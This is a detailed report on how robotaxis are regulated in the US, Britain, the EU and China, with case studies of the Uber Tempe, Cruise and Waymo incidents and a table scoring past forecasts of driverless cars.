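Tesla says the Cybercab already complies and needs no exemption. Before the launch, the company said it was relying on self-certification (Fortune, 2026). In early September, NHTSA said Tesla had not applied for an exemption (Claims Journal, *Tesla’s Rollout of Cybercab Is Marred by Regulatory Probe*, 2026). Tesla has a strong commercial reason to avoid one, because an exemption would limit it to 2,500 Cybercabs a year and Elon Musk wants to build millions.

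Tesla has not published its legal reasoning, but much may depend on the meaning of "applicable". NHTSA is examining how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some standards do not apply to a car with no driver. On 10 September, the agency sent Tesla an order with 21 requests, which Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes in detail.

In its order, NHTSA asks whether a person can drive the Cybercab with temporary controls attached, and whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify it. If it did, Tesla must explain how it could then remove them, because federal law prohibits making required safety equipment inoperative. The order does not establish that Tesla did any of this. NHTSA also asks for evidence against Tesla's case, including results from tests that the company considers invalid.

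Another request quotes the brake standard, under which "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA told Tesla that no manufacturer can certify that a vehicle without a foot-operated brake complies with that provision.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its reply contains one sentence, in which Tesla says the entire file is confidential business information. Some of the test data may well deserve protection, but Tesla's reading of a published brake standard is harder to justify as a trade secret. By contrast, the public docket for Zoox's application includes the vehicle's owner's manual, its emergency response guide and its training for first responders.

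Tesla's reading is easiest to defend for equipment that only helps a driver see, such as mirrors. It looks weak for the brakes, because the standard specifies a foot control. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed letting robotaxis run without brake pedals, and the proposal was still pending at the end of July, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The proposal suggests that NHTSA does not think the existing rule already allows this. Tesla could answer that regulators sometimes amend a rule only to clarify it, but NHTSA expresses no doubt about the rule's meaning in its order.

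Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, told Ars Technica that Tesla's decision to ignore the exemption process was "gobsmacking" (quoted in Bode, 2026, *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*). But Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said on an earnings call before the launch that Tesla had been open with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years and felt it had "a partner there". Both could be right, since NHTSA wants cars like the Cybercab on the road but must enforce its current rules until it changes them. Tesla and NHTSA may never resolve what the current rules mean if the new ones take effect first.

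Many of NHTSA's questions about the Cybercab arise from its lack of a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. Adding them would resolve those questions without changing the software, so the inquiry will not show whether the car drives well.

### Rewriting the federal rules

NHTSA began eight rule changes in the year to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026), and says existing standards remain in force until it finishes. By late July it had proposed new versions of the standards for gear shifting, defrosting and wiping, tyre labels and brakes. It had also announced plans in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* to revise the standards for controls, lighting, mirrors, stability control and sun visors.

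In the meantime, an interim rule lets a company apply a commercial exemption to vehicles it built before receiving the exemption. NHTSA is also updating its technical guidance for developers for the first time since 2017, covering subjects such as remote assistance and interactions with emergency crews.

NHTSA expects that vehicles without controls may no longer need individual exemptions once the revised standards are complete. That would end both the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year and the conditions attached to exemptions. Unless the agency replaced those conditions, it would no longer receive monthly reports or be able to restrict the weather in which a vehicle may run.

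The obvious replacement is a federal standard for driving itself. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for one. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029, though the project would run until mid-2029 if it takes the full three years. Equipment rules are much easier to write, so companies may be able to mass-produce cars without manual controls well before any federal standard governs how those cars drive.

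Federal standards for automated driving are hard to write partly because the law requires them to be objective, so a test must give the same result whoever runs it. A laboratory can measure a stopping distance to the nearest foot, but it is much harder to write a repeatable test of whether a car yields properly to a hesitant pedestrian. Developers could also tune their software to pass any fixed set of scenes.

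### Congress

Congress could give NHTSA more authority, but has been trying to pass a law on automated vehicles since 2017. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act that year, but the Senate never did. A 2026 bill of the same name would require makers to prepare safety cases and would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000.

The House transport committee released a second proposal, the draft BUILD 250 Act, on 18 May 2026. According to Baker Donelson, it would require a safety case showing that an automated commercial vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The case would have to explain how the system recognises the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), responds to pedestrians and cyclists, and comes to a safe stop. The draft would amend the rules for motor carriers, which mainly concern trucks and buses, so it would have little direct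 effect on robotaxis.

Baker Donelson wrote in its account of the July exemption that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled. The higher exemption limit would make a large difference to Zoox. Whether it would make the public safer depends on the safety-case requirement and on whether NHTSA could reject a poor safety case or only receive it.

### Texas, Arizona and New York

For years, Texas let driverless cars operate without a state permit. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, introduced an authorisation for commercial services, which Tesla has held since 24 May 2026. To get it, a company attests, among other things, that its vehicles are titled and registered and meet federal safety standards, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). Under the law, companies must also state that their cars can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if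 the system fails. The law does not set a minimum number of test miles.

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles authorises the company, not each model, so Tesla did not need approval for the Cybercab or have to notify the department in advance. It added 45 of them to its list of vehicles. Texas accepts Tesla's statement that the cars meet federal standards, and the federal government accepts Tesla's certification until an inquiry shows otherwise, so neither had checked that the Cybercab met those standards before it began operating in Austin.

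Austin has little authority over robotaxis. Its officials discussed the Cybercab with Tesla from October 2024, and Tesla trained the city's emergency crews before the launch. The city had logged 10 incidents or complaints about Tesla's automated vehicles since June 2025, including one car that went the wrong way on a temporary one-way street and another that ran a flashing red light. Ten reports are not enough to tell whether Tesla's cars drive worse than people do. The city cannot order a change even when a complaint is justified, but under the 2025 law the state can suspend or revoke a company's authorisation if its cars endanger the public.

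Arizona also relies on the company's own statements. Under a 2021 state law, a company files a plan for dealing with police, along with a written statement that its cars meet federal standards or have an exemption, can obey traffic law, and will reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. Waymo opened its first public driverless service in Phoenix under similar rules that the governor had set by executive order in 2018.

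New York state law has required a licensed person in the car even during tests. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the Legislature. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles do not help it qualify to operate without a person in the car, because the law sets no safety standard for doing so.

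New York's caution is reasonable because Waymo built its safety record on other streets and in milder winters. But a state can require a driver in the car while it gathers evidence and still specify what results would allow the company to operate without one. Without such a rule, the decision depends on current politics, including pressure from taxi drivers whose jobs are at risk.

### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle cannot legally drive itself until the transport secretary authorises it. The transport secretary must first decide that it can drive itself safely and lawfully, to the careful and competent standard already described. A named company takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge, the service also needs a licensed operator.

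After approval, the government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation and fine the company. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame, as Britain's air and rail accident investigators already do. No American regulator has a comparable body dedicated to automated vehicles.

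The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that it would allow small commercial pilots without a test driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme in the same Act. Waymo chose London for its first European service, and the British developer Wayve planned a pilot there with Uber.

A taxi-like pilot needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. London can therefore veto a pilot, a power that San Francisco and Austin lack. R Street's worry about different rules in every city applies here too, although the British government assesses the driving and the local authority decides only about the service.

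### The European Union and the UN

EU countries approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Since 2022, Regulation 2022/1426 has extended this to fully automated vehicles. A national authority, with the help of a technical laboratory, audits the maker's safety management, reviews its evidence, checks that its simulations are credible and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. The maker must keep reporting on safety after approval.

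The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a maker may use another measure if it can justify it. At an average of 25 mph, the target equals one death per 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million, well below the American rate of 1.09. Demonstrating this by mileage alone would take about 750 million miles without a death. An authority that has to decide before launch therefore compares the target with the maker's analysis and simulations rather than with a measured death rate.

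European approval is also limited in scope. As adopted in 2022, the rules limited fully automated vehicles to small production runs, which for passenger cars means 1,500 of each type a year. They cover services in predefined areas or on predefined routes, along with automated parking. Each country still decides whether and where an approved vehicle may drive, so a company with European approval could need new permission to operate in another country. Germany, for example, requires a person to supervise the vehicle remotely and separate approval of the operating area.

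The UN's vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, has drafted a global regulation on automated driving that could reduce such differences. The draft requires an audited safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring once the cars are in service. An expert working party approved it in January 2026 and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June.

The draft UN rule comes in two legal forms. One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, including Japan and most of Europe. The other is for a wider group, including the United States and China, whose members must each write the rule into their own law. A UN vote therefore would not make American companies submit their safety cases to anyone. It could still affect companies that want to sell the same car in Europe, because they would have to prepare the documents anyway.

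### China

Chinese cities decide most of what a robotaxi may do. A company typically tests with a person in the driver's seat, then moves that person to the passenger seat, and finally supervises the car remotely. The city must approve each step, and charging fares requires further permission. Pony.ai's services in Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai therefore depend on separate approvals from each city. Shenzhen put its rules into a city law in 2022, and Beijing's law took effect in April 2025.

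National transport ministry guidance from December 2023 lets fully automated taxis run without a person on board only in designated areas and with the city's consent, and specifies at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. This staffing ratio is easy to check, unlike a claim about software, but meeting it does not show whether the operators can help when many cars need them at once.

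In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars, which drive themselves on certain roads but need a person ready to take over. This moved China closer to approving automated cars in general at the national level, but it did not replace the permits that cities issue for robotaxis.

Staged permits let a Chinese city stop a company before it expands, much as California's do. The main weakness is that the authorities, who may hold good crash and mileage data, publish too little of it for anyone else to judge whether a permit was deserved, or for another city to learn from it.

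### Approval first or enforcement later

Supporters of prior approval can cite the Cybercab. Tesla put it into service based on its own reading of the law, and three months later it was still carrying passengers, while the public had seen no answer to NHTSA's questions. Enforcement after the fact lets vehicles operate while such questions are open, and one mistake in shared software can affect a whole fleet in that time. Under prior approval, the company has to wait to operate until the questions are resolved, so it has a reason to answer quickly.

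An authority can only approve what it can assess, and no regulator can verify a low death rate before launch. California gave permits to both Cruise and Waymo. Waymo gathered the best available evidence by driving in Arizona, which required very little, and that evidence would not exist if every state had followed New York. Arizona's openness also had a drawback. In 2018 an Uber test car with a test driver on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and the governor suspended Uber's testing only afterwards.

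The conditions on Zoox's exemption are a better model than either a signed statement or a single examination. The company starts with a small fleet in limited conditions, reports every month and has to ask before it expands. Regulators could track the crash rate while few people were exposed, instead of having to predict it from simulation. The same conditions would make sense for every robotaxi, with or without a steering wheel. Companies would object to the paperwork, and NHTSA would probably need a new law to impose the conditions on cars that already meet the equipment standards.

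| Place | What the company must show before removing the driver | Who decides | Powers after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, car with controls | Equipment meets federal standards; nothing about driving | The maker | Investigation, recall, penalties |
| US federal, car without controls (exemption) | Overall vehicle safety equal to a compliant car | NHTSA | Change or suspend operating conditions, stop the fleet, revoke the exemption |
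| California | 50,000 test miles with a driver, a safety case and an emergency plan; another 50,000 driverless miles before commercial service | DMV, then the Public Utilities Commission for passenger service | Restrict, suspend or revoke permits |
| Texas | Signed statements on federal standards, traffic law and safe stopping | State DMV, by company and not by model | Suspend or revoke the authorisation |
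| Arizona | Signed statements and a plan for police | The company, once it has filed them | Traffic enforcement; the governor suspended Uber's testing in 2018 |
| New York | No evidence is enough under the testing law | The Legislature would have to change the law | Not applicable |
| Britain, full system | Safe and lawful driving to a careful and competent standard | Transport secretary | Suspend or withdraw authorisation, fines, prosecution, incident inspections |
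| European Union | Safety audit, analysis, simulation, track and road tests | National approval authority, then each country for road use | Withdraw approval, require recalls |
| China | Staged local testing, with remote operators | City authorities, within national guidance | Suspend or withdraw local permits |

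## Recalls, investigations and suspensions after deployment

Regulators also need ways to find and correct faults in cars already on the road. In the United States, the process usually starts with an incident report and leads to an investigation, a recall and a software update. If the update doesn't work, a state can restrict or suspend the service.

### From report to recall

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its report under the Standing General Order five days later. NHTSA then opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of its investigation process, in which it assesses how widespread a possible defect is, what causes it and how dangerous it is.

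If the evaluation raises enough concern, NHTSA can study the defect more deeply in an engineering analysis. The company can announce a recall at any point, and NHTSA can later open a recall query to check whether the repair worked. Doubts about repairs are not limited to robotaxis. In October and November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on Waymo's software and others on Ford's rear-view cameras and on battery packs in trucks and buses.

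A robotaxi operator can usually carry out a recall by updating its whole fleet remotely, which is much faster than waiting for thousands of owners to visit a dealer. It may finish the update before it files the recall.

However, a software repair is harder to check than a new bolt, which a mechanic can see is in place. An update only changes how often a car makes a mistake, and confirming that a rare mistake has become rarer takes so many trials that engineers rely on simulation. The simulation may leave out the same situations that the engineers missed the first time.

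Federal crash reports also miss dangerous errors that cause no crash. NHTSA learned of many illegal passes in Austin because the school district reported them.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, runs separate investigations. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it does not assign legal blame and cannot order a recall.

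### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's ADS driving and a test driver behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the ADS classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
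|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately moving along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer around her |
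| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Test driver took the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. By default, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's test drivers routinely saw people do so.

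Uber had also restricted emergency braking. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, to check the hazard and give the test driver time to act. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

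By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, removing the delay alone would have helped little. If the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The software's larger failure was taking more than four seconds to recognise that she was going to be in the car's path.

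The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Volvo and Uber said the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. By December 2018 Uber was running both systems together, so the incompatibility was solvable.

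With Volvo's system off and Uber's braking restricted, the woman's safety depended on the test driver, whose phone was streaming a television show. The driver looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. In a police test at the site, an officer could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet, nearly ten seconds away at 45 mph.

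The NTSB named the test driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, which had left her poorly supervised. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its test drivers but seldom checked the recordings, even though the checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 people breaking its phone rule.

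People tend to stop paying attention when they supervise a machine that rarely needs them, a problem known as automation complacency. Uber's test driver had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Her inattention was her own failure, but Uber could have expected some of its 254 test drivers in Tempe to lose concentration, and it had removed the colleague who might have noticed.

Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning. Over the previous 18 months, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber. The fleet had driven that Tempe route about 50,000 times.

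Uber stopped road tests in every city after the crash. It resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. The NTSB recommended that Arizona have experts review a company's safety plans before allowing it to test. California's safety-case rule is closer to this recommendation than Arizona's 2021 law, which relies on companies' written statements.

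### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and severely injuring her.

According to Fortune (2024), the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, and it closely resembles the fallback in the J3016 standard, in which a faulty car moves to the shoulder. Here it was dangerous because the software had not detected that the woman was under the car. The police judged the Nissan's driver most at fault for the collision, but Cruise's software caused the dragging.

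Cruise described the crash as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. Cruise had not learned from those miles how the software would behave with a person under the car. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software (Fortune, 2024).

Cruise's dealings with regulators were a separate failure. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated them for Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), and Cruise (2024) filed the findings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. Its executives used it to rebut news stories that left out the Nissan. Just after midnight, staff drafted a statement for reporters that the Cruise car had stopped immediately. They did not yet know that the statement was incomplete.

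At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise manager told colleagues in an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met government officials later that day, including some who gave the briefings. A 45-second video of the dragging was also available by then.

Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video for the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, but poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in those meetings, because the company had decided to rely on the video to show what happened. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

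NHTSA also received a copy of the video that day. But Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA and out of a further report ten days after the crash, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash, and Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide. If the DMV had known from the start, it could have judged sooner whether the other cars were safe to keep running.

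Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. But the firm did not interview any regulators and could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. Smith (2024) pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, even though GM was also a client.

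In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. The charge concerned the written report, while Cruise described Quinn Emanuel's seemingly contradictory finding as covering the oral briefings. The omission from the written report is harder to excuse because a bad internet connection cannot explain it.

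Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions for three years. It also paid NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty, and the CPUC fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The total, about $2.1 million, was small for a company of Cruise's size.

Losing its service hurt Cruise far more. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and another co-founder resigned in November 2023, and a month later the company announced 900 layoffs, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

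An update could correct the technical fault but not Cruise's unreliable reporting. The DMV might have suspended Cruise for the dragging even if the company had fully disclosed it, since any car in the fleet could have done the same. The omission gave the DMV a second reason, because it relies on companies' own reports and cannot supervise a company that leaves out the worst part of a crash. According to NHTSA, Cruise later reviewed its earlier federal crash reports and amended four to add details about what its software had done.

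### Waymo and stopped school buses

On 17 October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses. It described an incident in which a driverless Waymo stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it. The car passed close to children who were getting off, then continued past the bus's extended stop arm.

The Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that autumn and asked the company to stop driving at certain times. In a follow-up letter, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so, whether it had a software fix and whether it would file a recall.

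Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. On 1 December, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. The school district concluded that the update had not solved the problem, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. It had counted 20 incidents by then, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December, after the district had reported that the repair had failed.

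A remote assistant's mistake caused a later illegal pass. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children and correctly stopped. The car's system then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

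The car would have been safer if it had never requested help. This differs from the usual weakness of remote assistance, which is that a car may not detect when it needs help. In its preliminary account, the NTSB does not explain why the assistant answered wrongly. Better training might help, but Waymo could also change the software so that one mistaken answer cannot send a car past a bus while its cameras still detect a stop arm or flashing lights.

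Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four before the Waymo and one after it. This does not excuse the Waymo, but it matters when comparing robotaxis with human drivers. To compare them properly, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed illegally.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to find out why Waymo's cars were still passing school buses. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The query covers 2,895 cars with the fifth-generation system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

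The update may still have helped. Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and March 2026, so its cars probably met more school buses after the update than before it. The rate of illegal passes could have fallen even as the number rose. Either way, the repair was incomplete, because the cars were still illegally passing buses a year later.

### Waymo and freeway work zones

On 18 May 2026, about six months after Waymo began carrying the public on freeways, several of its cars drove into active construction zones in California. Waymo paused its freeway rides that month. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they might drive past ramp closures into work sites, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026).

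Waymo vehicles had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times, according to the recall report cited by Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo returned to the freeways later in the year, after making changes meant to prevent more such entries.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past a traffic break, in which police vehicles slow all the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

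The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the order became public six days later. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the agency said the cars had kept entering places where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrective measures imposed after the May incidents. The DMV found an "imminent hazard", which allowed it to act without the usual notice.

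The order applies to both driverless service and driverless testing, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It kept operating on ordinary streets and continued to test on freeways with trained people behind the wheel.

Pausing elsewhere was a sensible precaution, because a car that misreads a closure in California could do the same in Arizona.

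To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV gave no date for a decision, and the restriction was still in force in early December.

Waymo said the US 101 incident "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and described the "recent freeway construction zone encounters" as "largely isolated incidents", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The absence of injuries is an important difference between these incidents and the Uber and Cruise crashes. Waymo's description of them as isolated is harder to accept after more than a dozen earlier entries and a recall for the same kind of error.

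Three entries without a collision are also weak evidence that such entries are safe. If one entry in ten led to a collision, there would still be a 73% chance that all three cars got through without one. Construction workers may be on foot in a lane they reasonably expect to be empty, so even a small chance of a collision at freeway speed is serious.

### Why the crash rate missed these errors

Waymo often answers criticism by citing its crash record. Its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so that comparison is not evidence that the cars can handle a closed lane on US 101. On the streets it covers, the comparison counts an illegal pass of a school bus only if it ends in a crash. A fleet can therefore have a very low crash rate and still repeat a dangerous error hundreds of times.

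Overall rates also hide errors in uncommon situations. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and encounters 1,000 closed work zones. If it enters 20 of them and injures one person, its injury rate rises by only 0.01 per million miles, which is hard to notice next to Waymo's rate of 0.67. The relevant figure for a construction crew would be the 2% of encounters in which a car drove into the closure.

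Waymo's defenders could object that human drivers also enter closed work zones, some of them drunk or looking at their phones. Without a comparable human rate, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars do it more often. The ban may also reduce safety, because it moves trips onto ordinary streets, where human drivers generally crash more often per mile.

These are good reasons to keep a restriction narrow and lift it once the repair works, but weaker reasons not to impose one. Although the DMV cannot retrain every careless driver in California, it can require one company to correct an error that its cars keep making.

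Waymo could make its next repair easier to judge by reporting how many road closures and stopped school buses its cars encountered before and after each update, and how many they handled wrongly. Its cars already record what their sensors detect, but Waymo would have to search the recordings for closures that the software failed to recognise. NHTSA could request the same figures in its school-bus query to find out whether the November 2025 update reduced the error rate.

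## Forecasts of driverless cars and what happened

Robotaxis arrived years later than most of the companies building them had forecast. The length of the delay depends on what each company promised, because people have used "self-driving" to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "self-driving"

| Meaning | First achieved |
|---|---|
| A ride on public roads with no driver in the car | October 2015, when a Google prototype carried a blind man alone through Austin |
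| A paid driverless service, open to the public, in one city | October 2020, by Waymo in Phoenix |
| Driverless service in many US cities (ten or more) | 2026, by Waymo |
| A privately owned car that drives itself anywhere | Not achieved by December 2026 |

Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025. It reached 14 on 2 September 2026, when it began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

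A private car has driven itself only once, in June 2025, when a new Tesla Model Y travelled about 15 miles from the Austin factory to its buyer's home with nobody on board. Tesla then replaced the robotaxi software with the supervised version, so the owner had to watch the road like any other Tesla driver.

In October 2026, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said customers' cars would get unsupervised driving "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). If the feature works only in certain places, the cars will still not be able to drive themselves everywhere.

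The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has kept a public scorecard of his own forecasts since 2018, points out that the popular meaning of "driverless car" has shifted. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he recalls that people first imagined a family car that needed no driver, and now mostly mean a taxi. Someone who promised driverless family cars can therefore seem to have been right because driverless taxis arrived.

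Brooks also argues that Waymo's cars are not truly driverless because they use remote assistance. The J3016 standard allows remote assistance at Level 4, so those cars are counted as driverless in the dates above.

### Fifteen forecasts

In the table below, the deadline for each forecast is the last day of the period named, and "about two years" means two years from the day of the statement. Caveats about regulatory approval don't extend the deadline. A forecast is met on the first day the claim was true as worded. For unmet forecasts, the delay is the time from the deadline to 5 December 2026.

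| Who | When and where | Claim | Due | First met | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012, signing of California's self-driving law | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | September 2017 | October 2020, without a test driver | 3 years |
| Nissan | August 2013, company announcement | Several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 | End of 2020 | Not met | Nearly 6 years so far |
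| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015, magazine interview | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | December 2017 | Not met | Nearly 9 years so far |
| Ford | August 2016, company announcement | A high-volume Level 4 car in a ride service in 2021 | End of 2021 | Not met | Nearly 5 years so far |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016, online essay | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | September 2021 | Not met | Over 5 years so far |
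| General Motors | November 2017, investor presentation | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | End of 2019 | Not met | GM closed the service |
| Waymo | March 2018, announcement with Jaguar | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | Not met | Nearly 4 years so far |
| Musk | April 2019, Tesla investor event | Over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure" | End of 2020 | Not met | Nearly 6 years so far |
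| Musk | October 2024, earnings call | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025 | End of 2025 | Texas service: January 2026; California: not met | 3 weeks; 11 months so far |
| Seth Goldstein, Morningstar | October 2024, press interview | Tesla could start a small paid robotaxi service in 2025 | End of 2025 | June 2025, with monitors in the cars | None |
| Musk | January 2025, earnings call | A paid unsupervised service in Austin in June | June 2025 | January 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
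| Musk | April 2025, earnings call | Robotaxis in several US cities by the second half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 | April 2026 | None |
| Musk | July 2025, earnings call | Robotaxi service for probably half the US population by the end of the year | End of 2025 | Not met | 11 months so far |
| Musk | July 2025, earnings call | Owners can add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet in 2026 | End of 2026 | Not met | Not yet due |
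| Waymo | 2025, expansion plans | Five more US cities in 2026, for a total of ten | End of 2026 | By September 2026 | None |

Eight of the 15 forecasts had passed their deadlines without coming true. Brin did best among the early forecasters. If rides with a test driver count, his forecast came true on time, because Waymo began carrying selected Phoenix residents in April 2017.

GM eventually delivered part of what it had forecast. In June 2022, its subsidiary Cruise began charging for late-night driverless rides in part of San Francisco, two and a half years late and on a much smaller scale than GM had described.

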